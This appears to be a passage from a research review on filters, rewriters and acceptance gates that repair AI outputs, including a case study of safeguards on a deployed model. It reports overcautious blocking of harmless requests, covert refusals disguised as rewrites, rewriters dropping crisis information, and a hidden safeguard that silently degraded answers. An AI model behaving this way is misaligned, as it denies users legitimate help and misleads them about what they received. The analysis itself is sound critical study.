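### Rewriting what the filter flags

The rewriting system that Hu and colleagues selected uses small classifiers that take the internal activity of Qwen3-4B, a small open model, as input. They determine the topic of a flagged answer and whether it should become a safer answer or an explained refusal. Qwen3-4B then writes the replacement using a prompt for that case, and the filter screens the result.

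The filter flagged 120 answers. The classifiers sent 37 for rewriting and 83 for refusal, and three of the replacements failed the second screening. Human reviewers judged the other 117 safe and relevant. Usefulness rose to 95.0%, slightly higher than with no filter, because the system turned harmful answers into acceptable ones and blocked very little.

Harmful exposure did not change, because the filter missed 30 of the 46 harmful answers and they never reached the rewriter. The filter's sensitivity of 35% limited the recovery rate to 35%, however good the rewriter was. A better filter would have reduced exposure. Screening the prompts stopped 18 of the 30 missed answers, which also reduced exposure.

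Raising the filter's threshold did not help it find the worst answers. Hu and colleagues set it to block only answers it rated high, and the published rates imply that it then blocked 22 useful answers and none of the seven that people had rated high.

The choice of rewriter made little difference. Across 11 designs, usefulness ranged from 94.1% to 95.0%. In five of them, automatic graders found one or two harmful replacements, too few to rank the designs. Using GPT-5 as the rewriter brought no measurable gain and took more than 17 seconds on average, compared with about half a second for the selected system.

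### What counts as useful

Only 16 of the 120 flagged answers were harmful, so at least 67 of the 83 that the system sent for refusal were harmless. If those refusals counted as useless, usefulness with rewriting would be at most 88.6%, not 95.0%. Counting them this way is probably too harsh, since an explained refusal is better than a policy notice and is sometimes the right reply. But the calculation shows that most of the reported gain over blocking came from more polite refusals.

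One prompt contained the claim that Hindus are less successful because they are not intelligent. The model answered that this was a harmful stereotype and explained what accounts for differences between groups. The filter flagged the answer, and the system replaced it with a short notice that the request violated a policy on stereotypes and a suggestion to discuss the evidence instead. Both responses received the top relevance score, although only the original rebutted the claim.

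Some rewrites also stayed relevant to the question but left out what it was asking for. The original answer to the prompt about fetish dating apps listed apps by name, with advice on each. The rewrite recommended "safe and inclusive platforms" for people interested in "alternative lifestyles" and "personal growth", without naming any. It kept some sensible advice about privacy and meeting in public, and reviewers judged it relevant.

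A later analysis of public data suggests that the usefulness measure can rate the worse system higher. An automatic grader checked for covert refusals, meaning supposed rewrites that actually decline the request. It found them in 31 of 146 rewrites (21%) from the selected design and in 106 of 230 (46%) from a design that had no refusal option and had to rewrite everything. The second design still had more answers counted as useful, 200 against 194, because a soft refusal can earn credit for relevance.

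The most worrying loss was crisis information, which was missing from some replies on topics close to self-harm. Hu and colleagues give no rate for this, because their records don't show how many of the answers they read concerned self-harm. The information could be missing from a few of those answers or from most of them.

Neither measure captures the loss, and the way developers tune a rewriter may encourage it. In the public version of the system, the score used to improve the rewriting prompts weighted passing the filter at 0.6, relevance at 0.3 and harmlessness at 0.1. It had no term for keeping sources of help, and an answer that never mentions suicide probably passes a self-harm filter more easily than one that includes a suicide hotline.

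The loss of phone numbers and names of support services during a rewrite should be one of the easier side effects to prevent. A program could compare the text before and after, and put back any that are missing. A developer would still have to make sure the filter doesn't then block the restored text.

### Public prompts and real traffic

Hu and colleagues repeated the comparison on ToxicChat, a public collection of prompts that people had sent to a chatbot. GPT-5 answered 5,654 of them, a different filter screened the conversations, and language models graded the results.

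| ToxicChat | Usefulness | Harmful exposure |
|---|---|---|
| No filter | 95.8% | 1.33% |
| Prompts screened | 84.3% | 0.28% |
| Answers screened | 92.6% | 0.62% |
| Both screened | 83.2% | 0.19% |
| Answers screened and rewritten | 96.0% | 0.62% |

The order is the same, but prompt screening does far less damage because most of these prompts were harmless. Hu and colleagues call this corroboration rather than replication because the prompts, model, filter and labels all changed. Rewriting also has the same limit as before. The filter missed 35 of the 75 harmful answers, and those 35 reached users with or without the rewriter.

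They also replayed two days of real traffic, 150,454 prompts, to compare screening both prompts and answers with screening answers only. The published rates imply that dropping the prompt filter reduced blocked conversations from 224 to 172. The number of harmful answers shown rose from 118 to 120. Of the 52 conversations no longer blocked, a net 38 had harmless prompts.

On these figures, prompt screening did very little for safety, but the evidence is limited. Privacy rules prevented anyone from reading the conversations, so an automatic grader produced all the labels and nobody could check them. The replay also had no relevance labels and did not test rewriting, so it can't confirm the gain in usefulness.

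When the system screened only answers, 22% of the conversations it blocked in the 1,250-prompt test had harmless prompts, compared with 81% in real traffic. A rewriter in a real service would therefore mostly handle conversations with harmless prompts, and its side effects there would matter more than the test suggests.

### Effects on groups and dialects

Average rates can also hide that a filter works worse for some people than for others. Two studies from 2021 found this in early attempts to "detoxify" language models (make them produce less abusive text). In *Detoxifying Language Models Risks Marginalizing Minority Voices*, Xu, Pathak and colleagues (2021) applied four methods to GPT-2 and measured perplexity, which is higher when a model predicts a text less well. One method multiplied perplexity by 2.1 on inoffensive tweets in white-aligned English and by 4.3 on inoffensive tweets that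 mentioned minority identities with words such as "gay" or "Muslim". With another method, stronger detoxification widened the gap between white-aligned and African-American English.

One of the four detoxification methods Xu and colleagues tested was a filter that generated ten continuations and returned the least toxic. Perplexity can't measure the filter's effect, because the filter acts after the model has made its predictions, so crowdworkers compared its outputs with those of plain GPT-2. Outputs from all four methods tended to wander off topic, especially when the prompt was in African-American English. Xu and colleagues traced the problem to the classifiers' training data, in which people had disproportionately labelled that dialect and mentions of minorities as toxic.

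In *Challenges in Detoxifying Language Models*, Welbl, Glaese and colleagues (2021) found that removing toxic documents from the training data made the model worse at predicting all text, especially text about marginalised groups and text in African-American English. After strong detoxification, most of the outputs that an automatic scorer still rated as very toxic were false alarms. In the most heavily filtered model, 30% of the outputs with high toxicity scores contained the word "gay".

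Filtering training data is not a repair layer, but Welbl and colleagues also tested a filter that drew up to four outputs and stopped at the first acceptable one. It seemed to affect all groups about equally. They warn that this is weak evidence, because the measure they used, the average prediction loss per token, hardly reacts to such a filter. If a filter accepts at least a share ε of outputs and a text has n tokens, the loss per token can rise by at most:

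−ln(ε)/n

For a 100-token text and a filter that accepts 1% of outputs, that is 0.046, compared with a loss of about 3.4 for ordinary text about actors. A filter that rejected nearly everything about actresses would therefore look almost harmless.

Recent audits show that the problem persists. *Lost in Moderation* (2025) sent over five million queries to five commercial moderation services. The services tended to flag harmless text about Black, Jewish, Muslim and LGBTQIA+ people, including replies that argued against hate speech, and to miss hateful text that named no group.

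Chance and Chang (2026), in *Policy Over Purpose*, tested eight language models, four of them built for moderation, on 300 posts containing slurs that the targeted groups have partly reclaimed. Members of those groups judged about 59% of the posts to be reclaimed uses. The models' agreement with them ranged from −0.10 to 0.30, where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect. Agreement was lowest for the slur that Black speakers have reclaimed. WildGuard, a widely used open filter, flagged every reclaimed use.

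The test was hard on the filters because the annotators had to assume that the author belonged to the group, whereas WildGuard was given only the post. WildGuard was also built to check conversations with chatbots, not social media posts. False alarms about reclaimed slurs matter less for a layer that repairs a model's own answers, because a model belongs to no group. For that reason, Welbl and colleagues argued that models should generally avoid such words. False alarms do matter when the model is quoting, translating or editing a user's text.

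The evidence on dialect is more mixed. *Not Safe for All* (Kim, Choi and Kim, 2026) translated thousands of image-generator prompts from standard American English into five other varieties and compared how safety systems treated the different versions. The table shows how often three systems interfered with harmless prompts. NSFW-T is an open text filter from 2022. PromptGuard adds a learned safety instruction to the prompt, and its column shows how often this made the image a much worse match for the request.

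| Harmless prompts affected | NSFW-T | PromptGuard | OpenAI's moderation service |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard American | 15.6% | 20.2% | 0.2% |
| African American | 32.4% | 43.6% | 0.1% |
| Chicano | 43.8% | 49.8% | 0.2% |
| Colloquial Singaporean | 21.3% | 42.1% | 0.3% |
| Indian | 15.7% | 39.7% | 0.2% |
| Jamaican | 8.0% | 47.2% | 0.2% |

Unfamiliar wording alone doesn't explain the differences for NSFW-T, since random typos that changed the prompts by a similar amount hardly affected its false alarms. OpenAI's service treated harmless prompts the same in every variety, but it caught slightly fewer of the harmful ones in most dialects.

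Kim and colleagues also retrained a filter of the same type as NSFW-T. When they trained it only on standard English, its false-alarm rate for the dialects differed from its rate for standard English by an average of 11.5 percentage points. When dialects made up 1% of the training data, the gap almost disappeared. This is encouraging, but the test was probably easy, because the retrained filters were nearly 100% accurate overall. Also, a language model wrote all the dialect prompts, and no native speakers checked them.

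Rewriters can also do damage by replacing a person's way of writing. *LLMs Silently Correct African American English* (2026) tested six open models on real tweets. After "But I ain't doing no dishes", five of the six were more likely to continue with "I'm going to stay in my room" than "Imma stay in my room". A safety rewriter built on such a model might standardise a user's dialect while removing an insult. *AraDetox* (2026) compared eight systems that rewrite offensive Arabic, and even the most conservative made about 94 word changes for every 100 words of the original. That system's name suggests it writes Modern Standard Arabic, so some of those changes may be translation out of dialect.

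None of these studies measures how a safety rewriter treats answers to different groups of users. Hu and colleagues don't break their results down by dialect or by the group a prompt mentions, although a filter's false alarms determine which answers get rewritten.

### Training the model to answer safely

Instead of repairing answers afterwards, developers can train the model to give the safe part of an answer from the start. Older safety training taught models either to comply or to refuse, depending on what the user seemed to want. This works badly in fields such as biology or computer security, where a student and an attacker could ask the same question. *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions* (Yuan, Sriskandarajah et al., 2025) describes how OpenAI trained GPT-5 with a method that judges the answer instead of the user's intent.

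The model first learns from examples of three kinds of reply: a full answer, a general answer without dangerous detail, and a refusal that offers alternatives. In the next stage, reinforcement learning, it writes answers and receives a reward for each. One grader scores how helpful the answer is (h) and another how safe it is (s), both from 0 to 1, and the reward is:

h × s

A detailed but dangerous answer with h = 0.9 and s = 0 gets a reward of 0. A bare refusal with h = 0.1 and s = 1 gets 0.1, and a safe partial answer with h = 0.6 and s = 1 gets 0.6. Training therefore favours the most helpful answer that is still safe. Helpfulness includes supporting the user's wellbeing, so in principle this reward would favour keeping crisis information, unlike the reward used to tune the public rewriter.

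Yuan and colleagues trained two models that differed only in whether they used the old or the new safety training. Human reviewers compared their answers to 2,000 real ChatGPT prompts related to illicit behaviour. The reviewers judged 90% of the new model's answers safe, compared with 87% of the old model's, and the share of clearly unsafe answers was a third lower for the new model. They found the new model's answer more helpful in 53% of comparisons and the old model's in 30%, with the rest tied.

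Automatic grading of answers to about 9,000 prompts gave similar results. Safety improved most on prompts with unclear intent, and the remaining unsafe answers were less harmful. Safety fell slightly on openly malicious requests, though Yuan and colleagues think the additional failures were mostly minor.

Helpfulness rose most on malicious prompts, by more than one point on a four-point scale. This measure has the same weakness as the usefulness measure in the moderation study. A bare refusal scores 1, a refusal with safety advice scores 2, and useful alternatives score 3, so much of the gain may come from better refusals. The human reviewers' preferences are stronger evidence that people value the difference. But OpenAI was evaluating its own method. The harm categories it reported also did not include self-harm, so the results don't show whether the trained model reliably gives crisis information.

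Training also doesn't guarantee equal treatment. *The Refusal–Compliance Tradeoff* (2026), an audit of many language models, found that some refused to respond to harmless statements about identity, such as "Judaism is my heritage and my identity," which one model based on Llama 3 refused. Models also tended to protect large racial and religious groups better than disabled people.

Neither OpenAI's study nor Microsoft's compares a trained model with an external rewriter on the same prompts. Training doesn't depend on a detector to pick out bad answers or add a separate rewriting step. An external layer suits developers who can't retrain the model they use, and they can change its rules in a day. *ALTSTEER* (2026) describes a method in between, which steers a model as it writes so that it still refuses but adds an explanation and alternatives.

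A developer can also combine the new training with a filter. GPT-5 had the new training when it answered the ToxicChat prompts, and the filter still caught 40 answers that the graders considered harmful, but it also withheld 183 useful ones. As training reduces the number of harmful answers, the same filter withholds more useful answers for each harmful one it stops. If the models in the 1,250-prompt test had given half as many harmful answers and the filter's error rates had stayed the same, it would have withheld about 13 useful answers for every harmful one it stopped, instead of 6.5.

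## Experiments on accepting or rejecting a proposed repair

A repair layer can let its editor change anything and then decide which changes to keep. The gates in Zhang's study act before revision, whereas an acceptance rule can compare the original with the revision. With a perfect rule, which would keep every fix and reject every new error, Llama-3.1-70B's accuracy on BoolQ would have risen by 3.7 points after revision instead of falling by 1.1.

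The benefit of a rule for accepting or rejecting repairs depends on how much damage the repairs would otherwise do. In *Return or Revise?* (2026), which studied answers based on retrieved documents, revising every answer beat never revising in every setup. A perfect rule could therefore improve on always revising by at most the share of answers that revision broke.

### Whole rewrites and single edits

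Suppose a rewrite makes 20 edits and each has an independent 10% chance of doing harm. Only 12% of such rewrites contain no harmful edit. A rule that accepts or rejects whole rewrites will either let harmful edits through or throw away many useful ones.

*The Value of Memory in Language Agents* (2026) compared two ways of accepting the same proposed updates to an agent's stored records. Accepting a proposal only if every item passed its check improved the records in 48 cases. Accepting each item that passed, as long as the items it depended on had also passed, improved them in 67 cases.

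A judge can also miss a bad edit when it is part of a broader rewrite. In *Same Change, Different Meaning* (2026), four language models judged the same meaning-changing edit alone and inside a broader rewrite, and wrongly approved it 23 to 60 percentage points more often inside the rewrite. DeepSeek, for example, rejected a change from "often" to "always" when it was the only edit, but approved a rewrite containing it and described the change as minor. Adding a checklist to the prompt cut false approvals by 24 to 76 points.

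Accepting or rejecting each edit separately works badly when edits depend on each other, as when a repair renames a variable in five places. It works well for misread characters in scanned text, because those errors are mostly independent.

### Vetoing edits to scanned text

Fonseca Cacho's system, EditVeto, works in three steps:

1. A language model reads the whole scanned passage and writes a corrected version.
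2. A program finds the smallest set of character changes that turns the scan into the rewrite, and groups adjacent changes into blocks.
3. A small model, the gate, reads each block with 60 characters of context on either side and estimates the probability that the change helps. Below about 50%, the original characters return.

The gate was trained on about 130,000 edits, each labelled by whether applying it alone would raise or lower the error rate. If the gate rejects every block, the output is the original scan.

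In the test described earlier, replacing only the known errors, rather than rewriting the whole passage, was worse than no correction (0.0562, compared with 0.0275). Of 13,167 marked stretches, the model, Qwen3-8B, gave an unusable reply for 5,229, copied the faulty text for 4,677 and changed the other 3,261. Only 331 of the changes matched the reference. In 970 cases, the model repeated the faulty text and added words from the passage that followed.

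Part of this failure came from the format. The rate fell to 0.0255 when the model rewrote a small window around each error and only the changes inside the marked stretch were kept. A full rewrite still did slightly better, at 0.0247, and undoing all its edits outside the known errors lowered the rate to 0.0229. Fonseca Cacho limits the conclusion to this model and prompt.

The table shows results on the OCR competition's test texts, which had an error rate of 0.0226 before correction. The third column shows the results if a gate with access to the answers kept only the helpful edits.

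| Rewriter | No gate | EditVeto's gate | Only helpful edits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 0.0184 | 0.0153 | 0.0134 |
| Qwen3-8B, fine-tuned | 0.0140 | 0.0114 | 0.0090 |
| Qwen3-32B | 0.0146 | 0.0119 | 0.0095 |
| Mistral-Small-24B | 0.0158 | 0.0116 | 0.0086 |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 0.0149 | 0.0106 | 0.0077 |
| Competition winner | 0.0050 | 0.0065 | not reported |

The gate helped all five of Fonseca Cacho's rewriters. On the cleanest German pages, each rewriter alone raised the error rate from 0.40% to between 0.45% and 1.48%. Adding the gate brought the rates to between 0.28% and 0.40%. The gate takes little compute to run, but training it required 2,402 passages with reference transcriptions.

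### The acceptance rule's own break-even point

The gate made the competition winner worse because most of the winner's edits were right, including most of those the gate rejected, and each wrong rejection restores a scanning error.

An acceptance rule is therefore itself a repair layer, applied to proposed edits. Its recovery rate is the share of harmful edits it rejects, and its harm rate is the share of helpful edits it rejects. Suppose a rule rejects 80% of harmful edits and 10% of helpful ones, and all edits matter equally. The rule does as much good as harm when 0.8/(0.8 + 0.1), or 89%, of the edits are helpful. If the share of helpful edits is higher than that, the developer does better to accept every edit.

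The gate also failed on one set of French newspapers, where it raised the error rate for four of the five rewriters. Qwen3-32B's rate rose from 0.87% to 1.10%, though keeping only the helpful edits would have lowered it to 0.50%.

Fonseca Cacho then retrained the gate on edits from more rewriters, including fine-tuned ones. The retrained gate lowered Qwen2.5-72B's error rate by 0.0043 before that model was fine-tuned and by 0.0011 after. It made no reliable difference for a fine-tuned version of the newer Qwen3.8-27B, whose error rate was 0.0072 without the gate and 0.0071 with it. Fonseca Cacho suggests adapting the threshold to each rewriter's precision, which would mean measuring precision again whenever the rewriter changes.

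In a similar case from the memory study, none of the 114 proposals from one model, GLM, did new damage. The acceptance rule still blocked some correct updates, and the average loss (the study's measure of error) rose from 0.013 to 0.018.

### Checks on mathematical answers

In *Guarded Repair for Harm-Aware Post-hoc Replacement of LLM Mathematical Reasoning*, Xia (2026) tested a strict acceptance rule on GSM8K. DeepSeek-V4-Flash had solved 95.60% of the 1,319 problems, leaving 58 errors. A program flagged 508 solutions as suspicious, and a stronger model, DeepSeek-V4-Pro, wrote up to three new versions of each. The system, GuardedRepair, kept the first version that passed its checks, or the original if none did.

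The checks are ordinary programs that don't use a language model. One recalculates the equations. Another looks for an equation that produces the final answer, so "276/12 = 23" supports an answer of 23, but "Time saved = 64" doesn't support 64, because that number may be copied from the question. A third uses word patterns to find misread quantities, such as a missing multiplication when the problem contains "each".

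| | Fixed | Broken | Final accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stronger model solves every problem again | 13 | 47 | 93.03% |
| Stronger model solves flagged problems again | 13 | 7 | 96.06% |
| Three fresh solutions to flagged problems, with the checks | 12 | 3 | 96.29% |
| GuardedRepair | 17 | 0 | 96.89% |

The supposedly stronger model did worse than the first one when it solved everything, perhaps because its answers had tight length limits.

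The zero in the last row was partly luck, since three reruns from the same first answers fixed 19, 13 and 12 answers and broke zero, one and two. Pooling all four runs gives a recovery rate of 26% and a harm rate of 0.06%, so the break-even accuracy is about 99.8%. The variation between runs also makes it hard to tell which checks matter. Without the equation requirement, the system fixed 15 answers and broke two, which is within the range of the reruns.

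The stronger model produced a correct version for 25 of the 58 errors, but this caution led the checks to reject eight of those versions. In one case, the new solution correctly worked out a daily calorie deficit of 525, but the word-pattern check raised a warning and the system kept the wrong answer, 31. Xia manually reviewed 50 such warnings on first answers and judged 44 benign. The checks themselves took almost no compute, but writing the candidates took 1,498 calls to the stronger model, or 88 for each answer fixed.

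*BiVerify* (Zou, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) uses more computationally intensive checks on harder competition problems. The model first works backward, testing whether its answer satisfies the problem's conditions, and then forward, checking the main claims in its solution. Algebra and constraint-solving software does the exact calculations, but the model interprets the results. If a check fails, the model revises either the answer or the check. A revised answer has to pass both checks from the beginning.

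Across 170 problems and seven model settings, BiVerify fixed 261 of 647 wrong answers (a recovery rate of 40.3%) and broke 22 of 543 correct ones (a harm rate of 4.1%). At these rates, the break-even accuracy is 91%. In the setting with the most accurate first answers (88.8%), the predicted gain was about one point, but the measured gain was zero.

BiVerify also rejects some good repairs. In 27 cases, the loop corrected a wrong answer but made it wrong again by the end. When the loop reaches its limit, BiVerify returns the latest version instead of the original, which is reasonable if the original has already failed a check. Among answers that went through backward checks in all four rounds, accuracy rose from about 13% to 30%.

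With DeepSeek-V4-Flash, BiVerify took about 28 model calls and seven minutes per problem. It raised accuracy from 44.1% to 71.2% with the model's reasoning mode off, but turning that mode on gave 88.8% without any repair. BiVerify looks better with GPT-5.4 mini, where it raised accuracy from 22.9% to 70.6%, compared with 50.6% for low-effort reasoning alone.

### Keeping what several samples share

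A system can choose which edits to accept by checking whether several samples agree, without an outside tool or a trained judge. Goto, Sakai and Watanabe (2026), in *Edit-level Majority Voting Mitigates Over-Correction in LLM-based Grammatical Error Correction*, had a model correct each sentence eight times and kept only the edits that appeared in enough versions. They chose the threshold on separate development texts. For website text, which had few errors, the best threshold was all eight versions.

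| Website text | Precision, one correction | Precision, vote | Recall, one correction | Recall, vote |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 9B | 29.4% | 40.8% | 63.9% | 52.1% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 19.8% | 37.9% | 61.5% | 33.1% |
| Qwen3-8B | 36.0% | 42.0% | 53.5% | 46.8% |

Even edits that all eight versions agreed on usually didn't match the reference, although some of them may have been harmless. Part of Llama's improvement probably came from removing unrelated text that the model sometimes added after the corrected sentence.

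Goto and colleagues also used the eight versions to compare choosing a whole version with voting on individual edits. Choosing the version that agreed best with the others changed F0.5 on the website text by at most 0.6 points, while voting on edits raised it by 4.4 to 14.0 points. If every version contains a needless edit, choosing a whole version will always let one through. The advantage of voting on edits was smaller elsewhere. On another English test, choosing a whole version raised Qwen3-8B's score from 56.3 to 66.2, and voting on edits raised it to 68.7.

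The vote rejects correct edits that the model makes only some of the time. It probably also rejects good corrections when a fault can be fixed in several ways and the versions split between them. On German learners' writing, which needed many corrections, voting lowered F0.5 for all three models. It also brought no gain on the website text for a model that already made fewer unnecessary edits after fine-tuning. The method requires eight generations per sentence, and the benefit levelled off at four to eight generations.

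Bilal and colleagues put eight solutions through four rounds of revision each, then applied the vote to the final answers. For some models and rounds, the corrections broke more answers than they fixed, but the vote still became more accurate because the breaks were scattered. In one geometry problem, a solution was correct after the second and third rounds and wrong after the fourth. The vote still chose the correct answer, 28°, because five of the other seven solutions ended there and the three wrong solutions all gave different answers.

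The vote fails when a wrong answer is more common than the correct one. The vote excludes the unrevised answers, so the method doesn't keep the original by default. The method is also hard to judge because it uses a lot of computation, and Bilal and colleagues did not compare it with a plain vote that used the same amount.

### How strong the signals are

No study here compares outside evidence, agreement and confidence on the same repairs, but EditVeto's results allow a partial comparison. Given a random helpful edit and a random harmful one, the rewriter's own confidence ranks the helpful edit higher only 62% to 63% of the time, against 50% for guessing. The trained gate does so 95% of the time on similar texts and 87% to 91% on the test texts. Removing all the confidence measures from the gate's input hardly changed its results. Wijesiri and colleagues also found confidence to be a weak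 signal in translation.

Agreement between rewriters looks considerably better. Fonseca Cacho also pooled edits from four fine-tuned rewriters and set a separate threshold for each level of agreement. An edit needed a gate score of 0.78 if one rewriter proposed it, 0.31 if two did, and only 0.01 if three or four did, so agreement between three was almost enough by itself. But models with similar training also share errors, as the panels of correlated judges showed.

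Outside evidence can be the strongest signal because it doesn't depend on the model's opinion. *What Do Explanations and Fixes Add to LLM Code Review?* ran the fixes that models proposed for programs that were already correct, and 28.9% of the fixes failed a test or did not run. Running the tests before accepting a fix would reject all of those. Some bad repairs still pass the tests. In *Reproducible Automated Program Repair Is Hard* (2026), the tests for 59 bugs, 9.0% of the total, passed after the researchers deleted one statement, which was very unlikely to be a correct repair.

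Tests can also reject good repairs, and *Decided or Open?* (2026) proposes a low-effort way to measure how often. Language models often reproduce the developer's fix exactly. If that fix lies entirely within the code the model replaced, the copy should pass, so the share of these copies that fail estimates how often the tests reject correct repairs.

Some rules check only the form of an edit. *MemMend* (2026), a system that revises answers about stored conversations, accepts an edit if its citations point to real records and the edit fits the text in the right place. It doesn't check that the cited record supports the new wording, so a well-formed but false edit can pass.

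Even a direct measurement of improvement can mislead if the sample is small. *TAME* (2026) tested rules for accepting edits to a model's prompt. When any rise in the measured score was enough for an edit to be accepted, 45% of the accepted edits brought no real gain. Requiring the rise to exceed one standard error, a measure of sampling noise, cut the number of accepted edits by two-thirds and gave almost the same final improvement (0.034 versus 0.037). A margin like this will reject some small but real improvements, though in this experiment they added up to very little.

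## Evidence from deployed systems

A repair layer in a live service can process millions of requests, which exposes rare and unexpected faults that a test would miss. Shortly after Anthropic released Claude Fable 5, a disease researcher reported that its safeguards had intercepted a session whose only input was the word "hello!", which few test designers would have thought to include.

Live systems provide much less evidence about net effect. A log records which requests the layer flagged, but usually not the answer the user would otherwise have received, because the service never generated it. Hu and colleagues partly avoided this problem by replaying two days of real traffic through different filters. Prevented harms are even harder to count, because someone planning an attack who gives up after a weak answer looks much the same in a log as a student who gives up.

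Complaints are also one-sided, because a user whose harmless request is blocked has a reason to report it, while an attacker whose request gets through does not.

### The launch of Claude Fable 5

Anthropic launched Fable 5 on 9 June 2026 together with Claude Mythos 5, which is the same underlying model with some safeguards lifted, for a small group of approved users. In its launch announcement, Anthropic listed the subjects that would trigger a fallback, at first to the weaker Opus 4.8, as cybersecurity, biology, chemistry and distillation. (Distillation means copying a model's abilities by training another model on its outputs.)

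The classifiers also block many requests that are probably harmless. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) calls these requests a "safety margin". A wider margin lets fewer harmful requests through but blocks more harmless ones. Anthropic made the margin for Fable 5 much wider than in any earlier launch, and in biology it covered almost every question.

The safeguards did well in tests with direct requests. When the classifiers blocked flagged requests outright, Fable 5 made no progress on Anthropic's cyberattack tasks, though those tests did not include attempts to evade the safeguards. An outside partner sent the model single-message requests for help with attacks, and it complied with none of them. These results suggest that the classifiers miss few obvious requests, but the tests didn't measure how many real attacks the safeguards prevented.

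### What "less than 5% of sessions" means

Anthropic reported that the safeguards triggered in less than 5% of sessions on average. This figure includes sessions in which the safeguards were right to trigger, so it is not a false-positive rate of roughly 5%, as a security practitioner quoted by SecurityBrief UK took it to be. It also counts whole sessions, not requests. If 1,000 harmless sessions contain 20 requests each and 40 of the sessions have one fallback each, 4% of sessions are affected but only 0.2% of requests.

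The average rate can also be low even when the rate for some users is very high. Suppose 3% of sessions involve security or biology, and the safeguards trigger in 90% of those and 1% of the rest. The overall rate is then only 3.7%, but a biologist would rarely get an answer from Fable 5.

The complaints fit this pattern. The practitioner reported that well over 5% of legitimate security prompts triggered fallbacks, and that ordinary terms such as "CVE", a label for a publicly known software flaw, often triggered them. *It blocked us at 'hello' Anthropic Fable 5 refusing innocuous prompts* describes the case of the disease researcher, Mike Famulare of the Gates Foundation's Institute for Disease Modeling, who reported a fallback on the first message of "essentially every session" in Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool.

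Something other than the word "hello!" may have been the cause. According to Anthropic's help page, the company also checks everything else the model reads, including stored memory, files and search results. Famulare reported that the session involved no files or tools, so memory or some other background text could have been the trigger, though nobody outside Anthropic could easily tell.

The same article puts the number of Claude users at 18 to 30 million. If 1% of them had a harmless request blocked, that would be 180,000 to 300,000 people, so there could be many complaints even if the overall rate is low.

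### What a fallback costs

A wrongly flagged request still gets an answer from a capable model, so the loss is the difference between that answer and the one Fable 5 would have given. Dianne Na Penn, a head of product at Anthropic, told Fortune (2026) that Fable 5 performed 10 to 20 points better than Opus 4.8 or other frontier models. According to *Claude’s Benchmark Problems*, the testing company Artificial Analysis saw fallbacks on roughly 8% of tasks in its ten-test index. If the gap on those tasks was 10 to 20 points, the fallbacks lowered the overall score by only 0.8 to 1.6 points.

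The loss is larger for developers who use the model through Anthropic's API and haven't set up a fallback. They get a refusal instead of an answer, so an evaluator who counts refusals as failures would give Fable 5 no points on that 8% of tasks.

The next version allows a more direct comparison. Anthropic's *Made with Fable 5.1* gives scores on Terminal-Bench 4.0, a test of coding agents, for Mythos 5.1 and Fable 5.1, which are the same model with different safeguards. Mythos 5.1 scored 60.9% and Fable 5.1 scored 55.8%, even though Opus 4.8 completed the cybersecurity tasks that Fable's safeguards intercepted. The safeguards therefore seem to lower the score by about five points, although some of the gap could be chance. This is the only test in the comparison with a separate Mythos score, so the loss on most other tests is probably smaller.

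A false alarm can affect more than one answer. After a fallback, the conversation stays on the Opus model until the user switches back. If the second message in a 20-message conversation triggers a fallback and the user doesn't switch back, Opus writes 19 of the 20 answers. Switching back may not help, because the classifiers read the whole conversation again and the original message can trigger another fallback.

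### The hidden safeguard

Fable 5 also launched with a safeguard that users could not see. It applied to requests related to developing frontier language models, such as designing chips for machine learning or building the systems that train large models. The safeguard made Fable 5's own answers less effective instead of handing these requests to another model. It could do this by methods such as changing the prompt, altering the model's internal activity, or using a version with a small amount of extra training.

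Anthropic disclosed this in the model's system card, a 319-page safety document. Willison (2026), in *If Claude Fable stops helping you, you'll never know*, quotes its estimate that the safeguard would affect about 0.03% of traffic, concentrated in fewer than 0.1% of organisations. If those organisations each sent an average amount of traffic, at least 30% of it would have been degraded. AI companies probably send far more than average, which would make the share smaller.

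Anthropic was worried about speeding up AI development in general. Interconnects' *Claude Fable 5 and new AI safety fables* quotes its concern about helping other developers build equally risky systems without equally good safeguards. A company spokesperson later added a national security reason, telling Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026), in *After backlash, Anthropic says its AI will now tell users*, that Claude should not help foreign adversaries optimise their chips.

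Willison's title comes from a post by Ready (2026), a developer who trains the search-ranking model for his small travel app himself. Ready argued that techniques once limited to AI labs are now part of ordinary software, so a developer like him could not be sure his work fell outside the restricted area. If Claude gave him bad advice, he would not know whether the model was confused, his problem was unsolvable, or the safeguard had intervened.

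Understanding AI's *Anthropic's Fable is the most locked-down public model we've ever seen* reports researchers' concern that the restrictions, and especially the secrecy, would stop academics from benchmarking the model. A low score could reflect the safeguard instead of the model's ability, and researchers would have no way to tell which.

Anthropic backed down on 10 June, one day after the launch. Flagged requests would now visibly fall back to Opus 4.8, and developers using the API would receive a reason for each refusal. Anthropic revised the system card to match and apologised for making "the wrong tradeoff".

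The change did not satisfy critics who objected to the restriction itself. Willison (2026), in *Anthropic Walks Back Policy That Could Have ‘Sabotaged’ AI Researchers Using Claude*, welcomed the notice but wanted Anthropic to drop the whole category. Jeremy Howard, co-founder of the research group Fast.ai, had argued that a lab worried about AI speeding up its own development should stop using its best model for that work and let everyone else use it. Anthropic kept the restriction and later added a similar one to Opus 5.5.

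### A stricter cyber classifier

On 12 June, Anthropic suspended Fable 5 for all users after the US government placed export controls on it. The government had learned of a report that outside researchers had bypassed the model's safeguards. Anthropic restored access on 1 July with a new cybersecurity classifier, which blocked the reported technique in more than 99% of cases. The company acknowledged that the classifier would also flag more harmless requests during routine coding and debugging, but didn't say how many more.

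The new classifier probably had only a small direct safety benefit. Anthropic said that the technique had reached only into the safety margin and that weaker models could produce the same results. If so, the classifier made ordinary programming worse to block something unlikely to be dangerous.

There are still arguments for the new classifier. Blocking low-risk requests may keep attackers further from the dangerous ones. The classifier also probably helped to end the suspension, during which programmers had no access to Fable 5.

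### Fewer false alarms

Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (7 August 2026) reports that an update cut biology-related fallbacks by about 85% in tests across the company's products. Anthropic rewrote the rules for what the classifier should block, describing harmless uses in much more detail, and then retrained the classifier. Questions about symptoms, lab results and coursework should now mostly reach Fable 5. Requests about virology, toxicology and molecular design still go to an Opus model.

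If the new classifier still catches everything the old one was right to catch, at least 85% of the earlier biology fallbacks in those tests were unnecessary. Anthropic checked that the classifier would still "generally trigger" on harmful and dual-use (both beneficial and dangerous) research content. But it did not publish a miss rate, so the net effect is unknown.

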